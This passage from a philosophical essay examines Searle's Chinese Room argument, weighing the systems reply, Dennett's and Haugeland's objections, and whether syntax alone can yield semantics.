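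This argument works well against someone who looks for understanding only in the man. It is more awkward once the man has memorized the rulebook, because the system that answers Chinese questions is then inside a person, and looking there for something that understands Chinese seems just as futile. Dennett would have to say, as he suggested in 1980, that the Chinese speaker is a second person and not a part of the first.

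### Searle accepts the levels

In his published answer, Searle says Dennett has attacked the wrong argument. He agrees that a whole can have properties its parts lack. For example, the behavior of water's molecules makes the water liquid, and he thinks neurons produce feelings of thirst in a similar way. He accepts the distinction between the man and the supersystem but calls it irrelevant, because "neither level has any way of attaching any meanings to the Chinese symbols".

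In his April review, Searle discusses a Chinese-speaking woman whose neurons have lost their connections, and a tiny, lightning-fast demon in her head who makes all the connections in the right order. He says that she would obviously understand Chinese, assuming that the demon fully restored the powers of her brain. This doesn't commit him to the systems reply, although Hofstadter and Dennett thought it did. He credits her understanding to the causal powers of a human brain, whereas the systems reply is supposed to hold for a system made of anything. But the demon doesn't have to know any Chinese, so Searle allows that someone ignorant of Chinese could do essential work inside a system that understands it. He therefore needs some reason other than the man's ignorance to deny that the room understands.

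Searle's reason is that the system has nothing except rules and uninterpreted symbols. Like the man, it has "syntax but no semantics", which he says you can see by imagining that the man memorizes everything. The memorizing now only helps us notice what was already true when the rules were on paper.

Searle doesn't quite give up the old argument, however. He makes almost the same inference as in 1980, that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. In the same reply, he says he has never argued that a supersystem fails to understand because its subsystems fail to. That is true of this passage, which reasons from the whole man to a system inside him, but this inference also needs a principle about how understanding in a whole relates to understanding in its parts. Since Searle insists that the real issue is how the supersystem could attach meaning to any symbol, it seems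 fair to set this inference aside and see how he does without it.

### The argument without the memorizing

What remains is this:

1. The system in the room only handles symbols according to their shapes.
2. Handling symbols according to their shapes is never enough to give anything a grasp of their meanings.
3. Anything that understands Chinese grasps the meanings of Chinese symbols.
4. So the system in the room does not understand Chinese.

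The argument is valid and has no premise about the man, so Copeland's examples of the cleaner and the captive don't affect it, and it doesn't matter whether anyone could memorize the program. In his review, Searle writes that, as far as he can tell, Hofstadter and Dennett's only answer to the memorizing is that no normal human being could do it. He replies that this is true but irrelevant, because "from syntax alone you don't get semantics".

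The drawback is that Searle's answer now depends heavily on step 2. Functionalists will say that the right kind of symbol handling is enough for understanding, so Searle must defend the step without assuming that the room doesn't understand.

His later statements take the same position. In 1980 he had used memorizing against more than one objection. He imagined a man operating water pipes connected like the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain. To answer the suggestion that man and pipes together might understand, he had the man do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. Searle (1984) leaves this step out. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a lecture for BBC radio, he says that as the central processing unit he can't figure out what the symbols mean, "but then neither does the whole system". He adds that all the replies to his argument have to be inadequate, because the argument rests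 on the logical truth that syntax alone is not sufficient for semantics.

In the 1990 article, Searle takes it as an axiom that syntax alone is not sufficient for semantics, and the memorized rulebook only illustrates this. He also says that the Chinese gym as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means.

In 1995, again in The New York Review of Books, Dennett quoted Searle's demand to know which of the three premises Dennett rejected, and replied that he had rejected all three in a 1987 chapter, at least on the interpretations Searle needs. Searle reread the chapter and said that Dennett had not even made a serious effort to attack them.

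### A definition or a discovery?

Searle describes step 2 in ways that are hard to reconcile. In 1984 he called it a conceptual truth and said that the Chinese Room only reminds us of something we knew all along. In the 1990 article he said that the Chinese Room "demonstrated" it, but also that at one level it is true by definition. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he called it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is not the same as semantics and is not by itself sufficient for it.

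Even if syntax and semantics are different by definition, syntax could still always bring semantics with it. Having three sides is different from having three angles, but every flat shape with exactly three straight sides has three angles. Searle therefore needs more than this difference in definition, and if he gets it from the Chinese Room, we have to ask again what the example establishes.

The memorized-rulebook case shows that the man can handle the symbols without learning what they mean. To conclude that the system doesn't grasp their meanings either, Searle would have to reason from the man to the system, which again raises the question of whether what is true of a part must be true of the whole. "But then neither does the whole system" sounds like an inference of this kind. If Searle means it as a separate claim about the system, he needs to support it separately.

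Searle sometimes argues in the opposite direction. In his 1995 reply, he says that the man doesn't understand Chinese *because* the program's syntax isn't sufficient for understanding the semantics of a language. Step 2 then explains the man's ignorance, and one could accept it as the best explanation available. But defenders of the systems reply can also explain his ignorance by saying that he merely carries out the steps for something else. The demon in the Chinese woman's head could be just as ignorant, and Searle agrees that the woman understands Chinese.

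### What does the system have to work with?

Searle could better connect the two cases by comparing what the man and the system have available. Suppose a committee is looking for a house, and neither its members nor its files have any clue to the address. The committee won't find the house by reasoning, however well its members cooperate. This doesn't depend on a general principle about wholes and parts, because the information has to come from somewhere. Searle could say the same about the meanings of the Chinese symbols. Memorizing the rulebook would then be a way for the man to check everything the system has, and he would find nothing that tells him what a symbol means.

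This gives the memorizing a modest use. It also makes the systems reply seem harder to defend, since its supporters have to say where the meaning comes from.

Defenders of the systems reply can answer that meaning may not be something you could find by checking the system's parts one by one, just as you couldn't find a melody by checking its notes that way. Searle's talk of "attaching" meaning also suggests someone who looks at a symbol and decides what it stands for. An English speaker who understands the word "hamburger" doesn't look at the signals in her neurons and attach a meaning to them. Searle himself says that mental states are "caused by and realized in" what the neurons do. If understanding can arise in a brain without anyone interpreting the signals, the lack of an interpreter in the room isn't enough to rule it out there.

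But Searle is entitled to ask how it would happen in the room, and he complains in his June reply that no defender of the systems reply "has even begun to show" this. Dennett's letter doesn't help much, because the running program he describes is attached to the outside world by sensors and effectors, and might control an oil refinery or guide a missile. He then imagines a program that controls a human body in all its activities, just as a brain does, and asks what causal powers it could still lack. If those powers are physical, he says, they should have effects that other people can detect.

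Searle answers that two systems can do the same work on different principles, as steam and electric locomotives can pull a train at the same speed. He is right that the same behavior doesn't prove the same internal workings. Dennett's challenge is still a good one, because Searle doesn't say which features of the brain matter for understanding. But the challenge concerns a program running a body, and the room only takes in and sends out slips of paper.

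### Is a running program only syntax?

One can also reject the claim in step 1 that the system does nothing except handle symbols by their shapes. In *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, Melnyk separates the argument about syntax from the thought experiment. Melnyk says the argument about syntax fails because it assumes one account of what a program is, and Searle gives no good reason to prefer that account to an alternative on which the argument doesn't work.

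Haugeland made a similar objection in 2002. According to Damper, he accused Searle of attacking a straw man, because serious AI researchers don't think of a program as mere syntax. Haugeland says that we must be able to describe a real program syntactically, implement it concretely, and interpret its symbols as meaning something. By "implement it concretely" he means that the program must have what Searle calls the right causal powers.

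The small program about the lamp has both features Haugeland adds. If someone rubbed out a stroke of the tally, the man's answer would change, and his answers make sense as reports about whether the lamp is on. A description of only the shapes and the rules leaves out both facts.

Searle gives an answer based on causal powers. In 1980 he wrote that formal properties have no causal powers by themselves, except the power, when something instantiates them, "to produce the next state of the formalism". Any other power belongs to the particular machine, and we could run the same program on something without that power, such as water pipes or a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. In 1990 he added that syntax is not a physical phenomenon like electromagnetic radiation, which might have undiscovered powers. In a 2010 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applied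 the point to *implemented* programs. Two systems can run the same implemented program whatever their physical makeup, so saying that they do leaves out "the biologically specific powers of the brain".

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that understanding depends on some special property of silicon. It is weaker against a functionalist. Searle allows that running the program gives a system one causal power, that of producing the next state in the right pattern, and the functionalist proposes that this is the kind of power that produces understanding. Searle says that it can't be, because pipes, stones and English speakers can all run the program without understanding Chinese. But a defender of the systems reply doesn't accept that understanding is absent in these cases, so Searle needs some other answer to the systems reply before he can use them as evidence.

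Searle's argument about interpretation is stronger. He has said since 1980 that any meaning in a computer's symbols is in the minds of the people who program and use it. People can interpret a set of symbols even if the symbols mean nothing to the thing that contains them. For example, someone who knows how to read tree rings can use them as a record of wet and dry years, but the tree doesn't understand the record.

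In the 1995 exchange, Searle goes further and says that even a program's syntax isn't intrinsic to the hardware, since an outside interpreter has to assign it. The objection to his claim that a stomach runs programs applies here too. But he doesn't need the stronger claim to answer Haugeland, because the tree-ring example already shows that being interpretable is not enough for understanding.

Haugeland therefore has to say what would make the symbols mean something to the system itself. Part of his answer seems to be that programs affect and respond to the world through "transducers", devices such as sensors that connect a computer with its surroundings. Damper calls this the essence of the robot reply, and it gives the symbols some connection with the things they are about. Defenders of the systems reply can't use it to argue that the original room understands Chinese, because that room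 has no sensor that responds to hamburgers.
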